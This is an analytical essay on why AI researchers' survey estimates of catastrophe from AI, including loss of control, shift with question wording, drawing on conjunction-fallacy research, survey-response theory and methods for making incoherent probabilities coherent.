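Tversky and Kahneman describe a less drastic version of the same idea. They think people find it more natural to judge how likely an effect is given its cause than how likely the two are together. In their account, the conditional estimate acts as an *anchor*, a number that pulls the final answer towards it. They don't believe that people deliberately answer the conditional question. In the example above, if every respondent moved a tenth of the way from 8% towards 40%, they would all answer 11.2%. The mean would be the same as if one respondent in ten had misread the question and answered 40%, but nobody would give a very high answer.

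### What people take "probability" to mean

Ralph Hertwig and Gerd Gigerenzer argue that many apparent conjunction fallacies come from sensible guesses about what the experimenter means. In everyday language, "probable" can mean plausible or credible as well as mathematically likely. If the experimenter tells a long story about Linda, people assume it matters. The containment rule gives the mathematical answer without the story, so they conclude that the experimenter wants to know which statement is more plausible.

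In *The 'Conjunction Fallacy' Revisited*, Hertwig and Gigerenzer (1999) tested this on 18 students in Munich, 15 of whom ranked the conjunction about Linda too high. The students then explained the word "probability" as if to someone who didn't know it. Only 7 of their 39 paraphrases were mathematical, such as "frequency" or "percentage". Twelve of the 15 who ranked the conjunction too high gave no mathematical paraphrase.

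This objection has less force against the AI survey. AI Impacts asked respondents for a number and gave them no story whose relevance they had to work out. Machine-learning researchers also use mathematical probability in their work. And people make the error even when the question doesn't use the word "probability". Tversky and Kahneman asked 59 people to choose between bets on sequences of rolls of a die with four green faces and two red ones. 63% preferred red-green-red-red-red-green to red-green-red-red-red, although the longer sequence is the shorter one with one more roll at the end.

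Hertwig had also objected to the word "and", since "we invited friends and colleagues" doesn't mean every guest was both. Daniel Kahneman disagreed that this explained the results, so the two designed new experiments together, with Barbara Mellers as arbiter. In *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*, Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman (2001) asked separate groups of students how many of 100 people like Linda would fit a description. They varied the phrase that joined "bank tellers" to "feminists" and the number of *filler items*, the other descriptions students judged alongside the one of interest.

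| Description | One filler item | No filler items | Five filler items, ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank tellers | 24.6 | 21.4 | 14.3 |
| Joined by "and" | 39.9 | 30.4 | 26.4 |
| Joined by "and are" | 40.2 | 21.8 | 22.8 |
| Joined by "who are" | 34.6 | 23.1 | – |

With filler items, every phrase in the table got a significantly higher average than "bank tellers" alone. Without filler items, only the phrase with the ambiguous "and" did. Kahneman suspected that people analyse a description more carefully when they see it by itself, and that comparing it with others leads them to judge by overall resemblance. The experiment with one filler item found no such effect for a second character, James.

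The two sides still disagreed about what the results meant. Two decades later, Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues repeated the work in *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*. The entry *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* in FORRT's online atlas of replications lists the outcome as mixed. The effect appeared for Linda but not for James, and the researchers found no evidence that ambiguous wording was responsible.

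The middle column is the most relevant to ESPAI because each respondent got only one explicit question and didn't have to compare it with a list of other catastrophes. The question was also fairly clear about which event had to cause the other. In the most similar experiment, people asked about the narrower event gave almost the same average as people asked about the broader one. The forecasters in Istanbul, by contrast, seem to have judged several events each, since Tversky and Kahneman used the same design as in their student study. The Istanbul result may therefore overstate how strongly a single question about a named cause would affect AI researchers.

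### Noise that raises low estimates

Random error can also distort averages, because there is more room for error above a very low probability than below it. Costello and Watts (2012), in *Surprisingly Rational*, built a model on this idea. A person estimates a probability by searching their memory and counting the episodes in which the event happened. Each time they check an episode, they have a small chance d of misreading it. If the event happened in a share p of the episodes, the person correctly counts (1 − d) of those and wrongly counts d of the rest. The average estimate is therefore

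p(1 − d) + (1 − p)d = p + d − 2dp.

When d is 5%, someone whose memory supports a probability of 8% will answer 12.2% on average. Someone whose memory supports 50% will still average 50%, and people whose memory supports a higher probability will, on average, answer too low.

When one person makes both judgments, this noise can easily produce a conjunction fallacy. If the narrow and broad events are almost equally probable, random errors will make the person rate the narrow one higher nearly half the time. But a split sample compares averages, and in this model the averages stay in the right order. If the true probabilities are 8% for loss of control and 10% for all causes together, and d is 5%, the average answers are 12.2% and 14%. The noise narrows the gap only from 2 points to 1.8.

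A reversal requires more noise in the narrower judgment. In this example, d would have to exceed about 7.1% for the loss-of-control question while staying at 5% for the any-cause question. Costello and Watts assume the same d for every kind of event, though they admit this is somewhat unrealistic and mention that the model could be extended to allow different levels of error. People plausibly judge complicated events less reliably, but the published model doesn't predict the AI reversal.

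The model also fits very low answers poorly. AI Impacts reports that in 2022 a quarter of respondents put 0% on an "extremely bad" outcome. If a person's memory holds 100 episodes, the number Costello and Watts used in a simulation, and d is 5%, that person would misread at least one episode more than 99% of the time. Even someone who remembered no such event would therefore hardly ever answer 0%. Respondents also have no memories of past AI takeovers to draw on, though Costello and Watts intend their conclusions to cover noise from any source, not only memory.

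The published quartiles give another reason to doubt that noise is the main cause. The interquartile ranges are 19 points for any cause and 29 points for loss of control. If the upper quartiles are round numbers, they are probably 20% and 30%, which would put both lower quartiles at 1%. Extra noise should have raised the lowest answers most, because the upward shift is d(1 − 2p), which is largest when p is close to zero. But the loss-of-control wording seems to have raised the upper quartile by 10 points without changing the lower one.

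Support theory and the noise model both predict that estimates for separate causes will add up to more than the estimate for all the causes combined, so finding such an excess wouldn't show which theory is right. In the noise model, the excess for n causes that don't overlap is (n − 1)d on average. The noise formula is also the same as the equal-share formula for dividing outcomes into categories, with two categories and a weight of 2d, so average answers to yes-or-no questions can't distinguish those two explanations either.

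Costello and Watts found a combination of estimates in which the noise should cancel. Suppose four random groups estimate the chance of catastrophe from loss of control, from deliberate misuse, from both together, and from at least one of them. Add the first two averages and subtract the other two. Under probability theory the result should be zero, and equal noise doesn't change that, because the formula adds d twice and subtracts it twice. For example, if the true figures are 8%, 4%, 1% and 11%, and d is 5%, the average answers are 12.2%, 8.6%, 5.9% and 14.9%, which still combine to zero. In their experiments, people's estimates gave a result very close to zero. If AI researchers' answers did not, equal noise could not explain the inconsistency.

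### Different standards of comparison

The psychologist Michael Birnbaum warned in 1999 that comparing ratings from different groups can mislead, which applies to every split sample. In Birnbaum's study, one group rated how large the number 9 is and another rated 221, and 9 got the higher rating. People presumably compared each number with others of similar size, as they probably did with −2 and 2 in the experiment by Leong and colleagues.

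The wording of ESPAI's questions could affect what respondents compare extinction with, though percentages leave less room for this than ratings do. Someone who reads about AI advances may compare extinction with everything else AI could bring, such as new medicines and cheaper software, and find it unlikely. Another person with the same beliefs who reads about humans losing control is already thinking about bad outcomes, and extinction may seem more likely when compared with those.

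Different standards can't explain all conjunction errors, because people also make them when they judge both events on the same scale. Tversky and Kahneman asked 147 students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. Sixty-five percent of the students gave a higher answer to the second question. ESPAI has no direct test like this, so Birnbaum's objection could still apply to its results.

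### Data that would separate the explanations

Existing survey answers could help test these explanations. If conditional readers caused the reversal, the loss-of-control group should have more people than the any-cause group who put only a few percent on "extremely bad" and then answered about 40% or more on the next question. An analyst could count these people in both groups. If the wording instead made catastrophe seem somewhat more likely to everyone, the loss-of-control answers should be moderately higher across most of the range, with no surplus at the top.

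A new split sample could change one feature of a question at a time:

| Change to the survey | Result that would support the explanation |
|---|---|
| State that humans must lose control and that a catastrophe must follow | Conditional reading: the loss-of-control mean drops below the any-cause mean |
| Ask about catastrophe "through loss of control, deliberate misuse or any other effect of AI advances" | Support theory: the any-cause mean rises |
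| Name misuse as the cause in place of loss of control | Easier story: this narrower question also draws a mean above the any-cause mean |
| Ask the same people the same question again some weeks later | Unequal noise: loss-of-control answers change more than any-cause answers |

The second change is the clearest test of support theory, because the old and new wordings describe the same event and a coherent respondent would give both the same number. The first change might also weaken an anchor, so researchers would still need to look at individual answers. If only the very high answers disappeared, misreading would be the better explanation.

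Researchers could test Birnbaum's objection by first asking everyone to estimate a few other risks, such as a nuclear war or a severe pandemic. Both groups would then have the same events for comparison, so the gap should shrink if different standards caused it. If respondents judge by resemblance, experiments by Mellers and colleagues suggest the gap would grow, because a clearly worded conjunction produced the effect in those experiments only when people had other items to compare it with.

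Such a survey would need about 960 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a 3.2-point difference at the usual 5% significance level, if answers were as widely scattered as in 2023. Four groups (the two existing questions and the first two changes in the table) would need more than 3,800 people, compared with the 2,778 who responded in 2023. About 2,450 people in total would be enough if the analyst also adjusted for each person's overall-impact answer and the correlation between the two answers were 0.6.

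## What the inconsistencies show about researchers' beliefs

AI Impacts interprets the answers as evidence of a real and widespread concern that changes in wording barely affect. Some critics think the answers vary with the wording because respondents had no probability in mind until they were asked for one. It's also possible that many researchers have a real belief that is too vague for a single number, such as "somewhere between 2% and 20%", and that they give different numbers from that range depending on the wording.

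### The claim that the median is at least 5%

Grace and colleagues call the answers mostly consistent because all the medians were 5% or 10%. AI Impacts concludes that the typical researcher puts at least a 5% chance on extinction or something similar, and describes this finding as "robust across question variants". But Grace and colleagues also count the effects of wording as evidence against the forecasts' accuracy, and AI Impacts lists "inconsistent and unreliable" predictions first among the survey's weaknesses.

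These statements are compatible, because the 5% median is a claim about what researchers think and the concession is about whether they are right. But answers that change with the wording also make it harder to tell what researchers think, so the claim about the median needs a separate check.

AI Impacts supports this by treating answers to the narrower questions as lower limits for the total risk. This works only if people who never answered the any-cause question would have given it a probability at least as high as their answer to the narrower question. This reasoning fails at the 10% threshold, because 51.4% of the loss-of-control group answered 10% or more, but only 47% of the any-cause group did.

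An error of that size wouldn't change the conclusion about the 5% threshold, though. When AI Impacts pooled the three explicit questions, at least about 55% of the answers were 5% or higher. The loss-of-control group supplied a quarter of the pool. If 4.4% of that group would have dropped below 5% if asked the any-cause question, the pooled share would fall by about one point.

AI Impacts doesn't need the inference, because random assignment makes the any-cause group a fair sample of all the respondents, and that group's median answer was 5%. Nearly all respondents also answered the overall-impact question, and 57.8% of those who did put at least 5% on an "extremely bad" outcome. The standard error of that share is about 1 percentage point, so sampling error is very unlikely to explain why the share is above half.

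This evidence is too weak to call the median answer robust. AI Impacts varied the cause, the time limit and the description of the outcome, but all four questions asked for a percentage and none gave examples of other small risks for comparison. The median might depend on either of those last two features. It is also unlikely to change much between questions, because so many people answer exactly 5%.

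A 2022 survey that didn't ask for percentages suggests that researchers' concern isn't just a result of asking for them. Grace and colleagues report that 36% of 327 computational linguistics researchers agreed in that survey that AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. But "plausible" has no fixed probability, and only about 5% of the people invited took part.

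### Numbers made up on the spot

The political scientist Philip Converse made the classic case that people answer survey questions without having an opinion. In *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), he studied Americans who had answered the same questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On some issues, such as whether the government should leave electric power and housing to private business, many people changed sides between interviews.

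Respondents' 1956 answers matched their 1958 answers about as well as they matched their 1960 answers. If respondents had been gradually changing their minds, the match with 1958 should have been better. Converse concluded that a minority had a firm opinion and that the rest answered almost as if they were tossing a coin. Political scientists call such answers *non-attitudes*.

Non-attitudes can be hard to notice in aggregate results, because changes in opposite directions cancel out. The mean answers to the explicit ESPAI questions were nearly the same in 2022 and 2023, but this doesn't show that any individual researcher would give the same answer twice. Testing that would require asking the same people again, and the published results compare groups.

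Later researchers softened Converse's view. John Zaller and Stanley Feldman, in *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response* (1992), proposed that most people have many conflicting thoughts about an issue and answer from whichever ones come to mind at that moment. The psychologist Paul Slovic made a similar argument about preferences in *The Construction of Preference* (1995). On these accounts, people construct an answer from things they really think, but they do so when they hear the question, so its wording affects the answer.

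The loss-of-control reversal suggests that respondents constructed their answers in response to the question rather than choosing numbers at random. If they had ignored the question, the randomly assigned any-cause and loss-of-control groups would have had the same average apart from chance, and chance is unlikely to explain the gap. Some respondents may still have answered at random, but the wording must then have had a larger effect on the others. If half answered at random, the 3.2-point gap in means would require a 6.4-point gap among the other half.

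Converse also checked whether people gave related answers on related issues, as he expected of those with a considered view of politics. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, found some evidence of this among 111 AI experts. Those who expected future AI systems to be tools without goals of their own also tended to think that people can always switch off a misbehaving AI and that others overstate catastrophic risks. People who made up each answer separately wouldn't produce that pattern. However, about ten participants were AI safety researchers with views very different from the rest, and in such a small sample they may account for part of the pattern.

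Field's survey also shows how little many experts know about the arguments. *Instrumental convergence* is the idea that advanced AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as preserving themselves. It is central to the case that humans might lose control of AI, yet 63% of participants had never heard of it or knew only the name. People can have an opinion about the risk without knowing the term, but many of these participants probably hadn't weighed the main arguments before giving theirs.

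Before reading anything about AI safety, 77% of the participants agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least 20% agreed with both statements. These participants may have had weak opinions, but agreeing with both is also sensible for someone who puts the risk at 5% and often hears others put it at 50%.

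### The published critics

Most published criticism of the AI surveys does not concern inconsistency between the wordings. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich says he declined to take part in the 2023 survey because he thought many of the questions took the viewpoint of people who expect AI to end in disaster, and because he objected to questions that told respondents to assume HLMI.

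The wording of the questions weakens that objection. Only the overall-impact question includes the assumption, and it drew the lowest mean of the four, so the assumption can't explain the higher means of the other three.

Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher who took part and later regretted it, complained that the survey raises human extinction without specifying a mechanism. The loss-of-control question comes closest to naming one, which may make it clearer, but it drew the highest answers of all. Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face objected to the choice of conferences, which concerns who answered, not whether their answers were consistent.

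Dietterich also doubts that most respondents carry out a careful risk analysis, and the survey doesn't ask them to justify their forecasts. The reversal supports this doubt, though Dietterich doesn't mention it. Katja Grace replied in the same article that it's important to know whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern. That is a reason to ask the question, but it doesn't show that respondents thought hard about their numbers.

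Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue more generally, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, that forecasts of human extinction from AI are guesses, because there are no similar past events or reliable theory to base them on. Insurers, by contrast, can estimate the risk of a car accident from past accidents, and astronomers can estimate the risk from asteroids using physics and the record of smaller impacts. Narayanan and Kapoor add that averaging the forecasts may not help if the forecasters share the same biases.

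This argument would be just as strong if every respondent answered consistently, since consistent probabilities can still be baseless. Narayanan and Kapoor come closest to addressing wording when they say that different framing might have produced different numbers in a forecasting tournament. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, also objects to the lack of data behind such probabilities, calling them hunches with a percent sign.

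Inconsistency still matters to their case, because it is one of the few detectable faults in forecasts of this kind. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one of them never answers below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a standard measure of accuracy would require about a hundred million forecasts to show that this forecaster is worse. Nobody will ever have such a track record for extinction, but a survey of a few thousand people is enough to find a reversal.

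AI Impacts responds to this kind of criticism by arguing that policymakers have to guess about the future whatever they do, since leaving AI unregulated is also a bet on how dangerous it is. It also points out that people have often claimed nobody working in AI is worried about extinction, and that even rough guesses can refute this. The guesses can refute it even if they are quite inconsistent. A researcher who was confident of safety would answer close to 0% under any wording, so someone who wavers between 5% and 10% isn't confident.

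### Beliefs too vague for a single number

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) object in *What are AI researchers worried about?* that asking experts for a probability conceals their uncertainty. Narayanan and Kapoor say in a footnote that a forecaster's true belief tends to be a wide range rather than a single value. If so, two different answers from the same person could both be honest reports of one belief.

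The political scientist Christopher Achen defended ordinary voters in a similar way in *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response* (1975). He argued that much of the switching Converse had found came from vague questions, which can draw different answers from people whose opinions haven't changed. When he corrected for this statistically, the opinions looked far more stable.

Here is how it could work for an invented AI researcher.

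| | Loss of control | Any cause |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest probability the researcher finds reasonable | 2% | 3% |
| Highest probability the researcher finds reasonable | 15% | 20% |
| Answer the researcher would give | 10% | 5% |

The two ranges are consistent with the containment rule, because both limits are higher for the broader event. The answers violate the rule even though each lies within its range. If the researcher saw the two questions together, they would still have to change one answer, but they might not feel that anything important had changed.

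This explanation only works for reversals up to a certain size. The researcher could produce a reversal of at most 12 points, by answering 15% for loss of control and 3% for any cause. A person's reversal can't be larger than the width of their range for any cause, because the top of their range for loss of control can't be higher than the top of their range for any cause. A larger reversal would mean that the beliefs themselves are inconsistent.

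The same limit applies to averages, so the ranges must be at least 3.2 points wide on average to produce the 3.2-point gap in the 2023 means. They must be wider if respondents think other causes contribute to the risk. Suppose a quarter of the risk comes from other causes, so that both ends of the range for loss of control are three-quarters of those for any cause. The average range for any cause must then run from 16.2% or lower to about 26% or higher, a width of at least nearly 10 points.

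Even that assumes that people always answer one wording with the bottom of their range and the other with the top. If their answers instead fall a quarter and three-quarters of the way up, the average range has to run from about 11% to 31%. Many people could easily be that unsure about the future of AI, so vague beliefs could explain the reversal.

Vague beliefs could explain almost any result of this size. They also don't predict which wording will get higher answers, so the explanation has to be combined with one of the psychological explanations for the reversal. Researchers could make the idea testable by asking a random group for the lowest and highest probabilities they find reasonable. An average gap of 2 points between the two would rule out vagueness as a full explanation of the reversal, while a gap of 20 points would make it quite plausible.

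### When example odds change the answers

Karger and colleagues found a much larger effect of wording when they surveyed members of the public alongside their 2022 forecasting tournament. When asked for a percentage, the typical respondent put the risk of human extinction from AI at 5%. When the researchers instead gave examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying from lightning, and asked for an answer in the form "1 in X", the median was about 1 in 15 million. The first figure is 750,000 times the second.

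The respondents probably had no view about the size of the risk beyond a sense that it was low. It makes little sense to call this one imprecise belief, because a range that includes both answers covers everything from a negligible risk to one that would justify emergency measures. The experiment doesn't show what changed their answers, because the examples and the "1 in X" format were introduced together. It also doesn't show that the lower answer is closer to what people really think, since a list of very rare events may pull estimates down too far.

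Grace and colleagues accept that something similar might affect AI researchers, though they expect technical training to reduce it. AI Impacts gives several reasons to doubt that it matters much for the survey:

- Someone who means 0.0001% but feels obliged to enter a whole number would choose 0% or 1%, not 5%.
- Many respondents answered 10% or more. It would be odd if those answers were also failed attempts to express tiny probabilities.
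- The effect is surprising, and AI Impacts knows of only one study that has found it.
- Researchers who have thought a lot about the subject have probably compared it with other unlikely events, yet they don't give lower answers.

The first reason rules out a simple rounding error, but the public could also enter 0% or 1%, and their median was 5% too. People may write 5% because it seems a natural way to say "unlikely". The second reason has the same weakness, because people might just as easily turn a vague sense that something is "possible" into 10% or 20%. Having only one study is a good reason for caution about the size of the effect, but nobody seems to have tried the same thing on ESPAI respondents.

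A future ESPAI could settle much of this by showing examples to a random half of respondents and, independently, asking a random half for odds. If the median stayed near 5% in all four groups, there would be much stronger evidence that it reflects a real belief. If the median dropped to one in a million among respondents shown examples, the present figure would probably reflect the question's format more than researchers' opinions.

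### People who had thought about it before

The fourth reason on AI Impacts' list is based on the higher median answer to the explicit questions, 9% against 5%, among respondents who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" about the social impacts of advanced AI. The survey describes "a lot" as having thought enough to have one's own views. This group had 1,113 people, about 41% of those who answered the overall-impact question. Another 621 people had thought about these impacts "a little" or "very little".

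The median was higher than 5% among respondents with views of their own, which suggests that the 5% median didn't come only from people inventing a number for a subject they had never considered. It also counts against the idea that more thought would reduce the answers to tiny fractions of a percent. This isn't proof, since people may think about AI risk because they are already worried, as Grace and colleagues point out. In Field's survey, the participants who knew least about AI safety were the least concerned, but this likewise doesn't show that learning more would have changed their minds.

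The medians may exaggerate the effect of prior thought, as they exaggerated the reversal. Another table by Grace and colleagues appears to show a far greater contrast, but one of its figures can't be right. According to the table, 71% of those who had thought a lot put more than 10% on an "extremely bad" outcome, compared with 34% of those who had thought little. The same paper gives a median of 5% for both groups, which rules out the 71%. That figure would also mean that almost none of the roughly 970 people who had thought about it a moderate amount put more than 10% on that outcome, since only 38% of all respondents put even 10% or more on it.

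The table gives 41% as the matching figure for "extremely good" outcomes. If the 41% and the 71% were swapped, the figures are all consistent, and about 37% of the moderate group would be in the higher category. The figures for "extremely bad" outcomes would then be 41% and 34%. This difference is still unlikely to be due to chance, but it is small for a comparison between people with their own views and people who had barely considered the matter.

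None of these figures shows whether people who had thought more were also more consistent. To find out, an analyst would have to compare the loss-of-control and any-cause answers within each group. The data are public, but nobody seems to have published the comparison.

Comparing people who had thought a lot with those who had thought little might not be conclusive. About 270 of the 1,113 people who had thought a lot should have received the loss-of-control question and 540 the any-cause question, compared with about 150 and 300 of the 621 who had thought little. If answers are as scattered within each group as in the whole sample, the standard error of the gap between answers to the two questions is about 1.9 points in the larger group and 2.5 in the smaller one. The two groups' gaps would have to differ by about 6 points for chance to be an unlikely explanation, so a 4-point reversal that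 occurred only among people who had thought little would go undetected.

If the reversal shrank when people thought more, it would be hard to tell whether they had replaced invented numbers with real beliefs or narrowed a vague belief they already held. If it stayed the same size, lack of thought would be a poor explanation. Expertise doesn't guarantee consistency, since professional forecasters rated an invasion and a diplomatic break together as more likely than the break alone.

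### What researchers worry about most

In June and July 2024, O'Donovan and colleagues asked AI researchers "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and let them answer in their own words. Of the 3,718 answers, only 3.4% mentioned existential risk, compared with 10.6% for malicious use, 9.9% for misuse and 8.8% for misinformation. O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers tend to see AI as a normal technology and worry mainly about how people use it.

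This is consistent with a median probability of 5%. A researcher may put a 5% chance on AI causing human extinction eventually and a 90% chance on fake videos influencing the next election. If asked for one worry, they may well name the fake videos, which are more likely, closer in time and perhaps easier to do something about. Even if every researcher gave extinction a 5% chance, the share who named it as their main worry could be anything from 0% to 100%.

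In the 2023 ESPAI, 86% of the respondents who rated eleven scenarios thought AI spreading false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, the highest figure for any scenario. Catastrophe from a powerful AI system with the wrong goals came seventh in Grace and colleagues' list. Optimism is also compatible with seeing a 5% risk of a terrible outcome. In the same survey, nearly half of the 68% of respondents who thought good outcomes from HLMI more likely than bad ones put at least 5% on an "extremely bad" outcome.

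Even among experts, AI risks can rank differently by concern than by severity. In a study reported in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts chose the three areas of AI risk that most concerned them for 2025 to 2030. Overreliance on AI and its unsafe use ranked eighth out of 24 by the number of experts who chose it, but twentieth by severity rating. This may be partly because the experts rated severity only in their own fields but could choose their top concerns from the whole list.

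The 3.4% also leaves out some people with closely related fears. O'Donovan and colleagues put "alignment and control" (4.0%) and "disempowerment" (1.0%) in separate categories, although ESPAI's explicit questions cover both loss of control and severe disempowerment. An answer could belong to up to three categories, so between 4.0% and 8.4% of answers fell into at least one of these two or the 3.4% category. Not all of those answers were about catastrophe, since the example given for alignment is about relying on AI for high-stakes decisions. Karanam, who sorted most of the answers, agrees in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the 3% figure "doesn't tell the full story" but still thinks such fears are a small part of what researchers worry about.

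A better argument for doubting the 5% is that most researchers didn't name extinction as a worry. If they weighed each danger by its probability and the number of deaths it would cause, a 5% chance of killing 8 billion people would count as 400 million expected deaths. Hardly any other worry on the list could compare, so most of them should have named extinction. Either they don't choose their worries this way, or the 5% they give in a survey has little influence on how they think about AI.

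Most people don't worry about risks in proportion to how likely and how bad they are. Someone with a 5% chance of a serious illness may worry more about an unpaid bill. In the 2023 ESPAI, 70% of respondents asked about safety research said society should prioritize it more than it does now, which suggests they didn't think the risk should be ignored. But the survey defined safety research as any work mainly aimed at reducing the risks of AI, so people could support it because of misinformation or bias rather than extinction. To connect researchers' probability estimates to what they would do, a survey would have to ask the same people for their estimate and how much they would give up to reduce the risk.

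## Combining inconsistent answers into one estimate

Anyone who wants to quote a single probability from ESPAI has to decide how to handle inconsistent answers. They can report the answers to one wording of the question, report the range across all wordings, or adjust the numbers to make them coherent.

### One wording or the whole range

Some writers report the answer to only one wording of the question. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a review of dangers from AI, gives only the 14.4% mean from the 100-year question and calls it "extinction risk", a label that leaves out disempowerment. A writer who preferred the loss-of-control question could quote 19.4% from the same survey. Readers who saw the two figures separately might think that two surveys disagreed.

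If a summary can include only one number, the any-cause answer is the natural choice, because it covers the whole risk and half of the respondents got that question. But using it alone leaves out the other half's answers, and it will be too low if respondents overlooked some dangers because the question didn't name any.

Grace and colleagues report in their abstract that between 37.8% and 51.4% of respondents put at least a 10% chance on outcomes as bad as extinction. This range shows that wording matters, but some of the spread is legitimate because the questions cover different events.

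Readers may also mistake the range across wordings for the uncertainty about the risk. The means of the three explicit questions run from 14.4% to 19.4%, but individual researchers' answers vary far more. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) shows from the public data that the middle 90% of answers to the any-cause question run from 0% to 70%.

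### The nearest coherent numbers

*Aggregating disparate estimates of chance* (Osherson and Vardi, 2006) considers a panel of experts who judge different but related events, so their combined answers are probably incoherent. Its method makes the answers coherent while changing them as little as possible. *Scalable Algorithms for Aggregating Disparate Forecasts of Probability* (Predd, Kulkarni and colleagues) explains that "as little as possible" means the smallest sum of squared changes. If several people judged the same event, the analyst can use their mean and multiply its squared change by the number of people.

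Nobody seems to have published such an adjustment for ESPAI, but the 2023 means are enough to make one. Let a, c and h be the adjusted percentages for any cause, loss of control and the 100-year question. The analyst looks for the values that minimise

1,321 × (a − 16.2)² + 661 × (c − 19.4)² + 655 × (h − 14.4)²,

on the condition that neither c nor h exceeds a. The published means break this condition because 19.4 is greater than 16.2. The smallest change that repairs it moves the two figures towards each other until they meet at their weighted average:

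(1,321 × 16.2 + 661 × 19.4) / (1,321 + 661) ≈ 17.3.

The any-cause figure rises by 1.1 points and the loss-of-control figure falls by 2.1 points. The loss-of-control figure changes more because fewer people answered that question. The 100-year mean stays at 14.4% because it is already below 17.3%.

These numbers are coherent but hard to believe. If the probability is 17.3% both for any cause and for loss of control, no probability is left for deliberate misuse, war or any other AI cause. This happens because the method adjusts the numbers only until they satisfy the rule, which they do once the two are equal. An analyst who thinks other causes matter has to add that as a further condition.

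| Minimum share of the risk from other causes | Any cause | Loss of control | Other causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.3% | 17.3% | 0% |
| A quarter | 18.3% | 13.7% | 4.6% |
| Half | 18.7% | 9.4% | 9.4% |

(The last row doesn't add up exactly because of rounding.) A half is roughly the share that AI safety researchers in Clarke and colleagues' 2020 survey attributed to other causes. The total hardly depends on the added condition, but the loss-of-control figure depends on it so much that this figure mostly reflects the analyst's own opinion.

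### What the adjustment assumes

Predd and colleagues point out that least squares gives the most likely coherent values if every answer is a coherent value plus random error and the errors are equally large for every question. The second condition matters little here. The loss-of-control answers are more scattered than the any-cause answers, but allowing for this only lowers the estimate from 17.3% to 17.1%.

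Chance is unlikely to have produced the reversal, though. If the error is systematic, the right correction depends on its cause. Some respondents may have taken the loss of control for granted and estimated only what would follow. Their answers would then be weak evidence about the total risk, and the any-cause mean should stay at 16.2%. Alternatively, the any-cause question may not have made respondents think of loss of control. The loss-of-control group would then have been better informed, and the total should be at least 19.4%, so the adjusted figure of 17.3% is wrong either way.

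The weights also make the estimate depend on the survey's design. The same calculation for 2022 gives 18.2%, so the adjusted total appears to drop by almost a percentage point between the surveys, even though the any-cause mean rose. The apparent drop comes from a change in who answered the loss-of-control question: 52% of the people in the 2022 calculation, compared with 33% in 2023. With the 2023 proportions, the 2022 figure would also be 17.3%.

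Adding the overall-impact question makes a bigger difference. If the analyst assumes that HLMI will certainly exist and that every AI catastrophe counts as an extremely bad result of it, the "extremely bad" figure can't be lower than the any-cause figure. Including the 2,704 answers to the overall-impact question, which have a mean of 9.0%, brings all four figures to 12.7%. That leaves no probability for later centuries or for other extremely bad outcomes.

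Other methods might avoid some of these problems, but there are few. In a split sample, different people answer different questions, and Pettigrew (2022), in *Aggregating agents with opinions about different propositions*, finds undesirable features in the existing proposals for pooling the opinions of people who judged different things.

### Accuracy when the outcome is known

One argument for adjusting inconsistent answers is mathematical. Researchers often grade forecasts with the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (2007) proves that for any incoherent set of probabilities, some coherent set scores better whatever happens. The proof covers the Brier score and every other *proper* rule, meaning one that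 rewards people for stating the probability they believe.

If one person gave the two 2023 means as answers and both were weighted equally, the nearest coherent pair would be 17.8% and 17.8%. The total Brier scores are as follows.

| What happens | Score for 16.2% and 19.4% | Score for 17.8% and 17.8% |
|---|---|---|
| No AI catastrophe | 0.0639 | 0.0634 |
| Catastrophe from loss of control | 1.3519 | 1.3514 |
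| Catastrophe from another AI cause | 0.7399 | 0.7074 |

The adjusted pair always does better than the original pair, but in two of the three cases only very slightly. The theorem compares only these two pairs, so we can't use it to tell whether 17.8% is better than 1% or 90%.

Experiments have found larger gains. In *Coherent probability from incoherent judgment*, Osherson, Lane and colleagues (2001) asked college students to estimate the chances of simple and complex weather events. None of the students gave coherent estimates, and the nearest coherent estimates were reliably more accurate than the students' own.

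Predd and colleagues reanalysed five sets of forecasts, including one that Osherson and Vardi had used. In that set, 47 business students each estimated the chances of 34 events involving ten stocks. Most of the events joined two simpler ones with "and" or "or".

| Estimates of the stock events | Average Brier score |
|---|---|
| Each student's own answers | 0.309 |
| Each student's answers, made coherent | 0.273 |
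| Plain average of the group | 0.286 |
| Group's answers, made coherent together | 0.245 |

Making the group's answers coherent clearly worked better than averaging them. But answering 50% to every question would have scored 0.25, so the adjustment turned very poor forecasts into ones barely better than uninformed guesses. In the other four sets, which covered the economy, two basketball games and the Houston property market, the adjusted group estimate beat the plain average by only 0.005 to 0.015.

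An analyst can also give more weight to people whose answers are more coherent. *Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts* reports improvements of up to 30% over a simple average. *The Wisdom of the Coherent*, by Collins, Mandel and colleagues, describes the design and reanalyses the data. Fifty-eight psychology students judged four related statements on each of 60 topics. For example, they gave the probability that Neil Armstrong was the first man on the moon, that Buzz Aldrin was, that one of the two was, and that Armstrong was not. One group judged the four related statements in a row, and the other judged them far apart.

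Collins and colleagues first made everyone's answers coherent, so any further gain in accuracy had to come from the weighting. In the best case, weighting reduced the average error by 21.4%. It worked better when related statements were far apart, because students could no longer stay consistent just by remembering their previous answer. Those who stayed consistent usually did so because they knew the facts.

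### Why extinction is different

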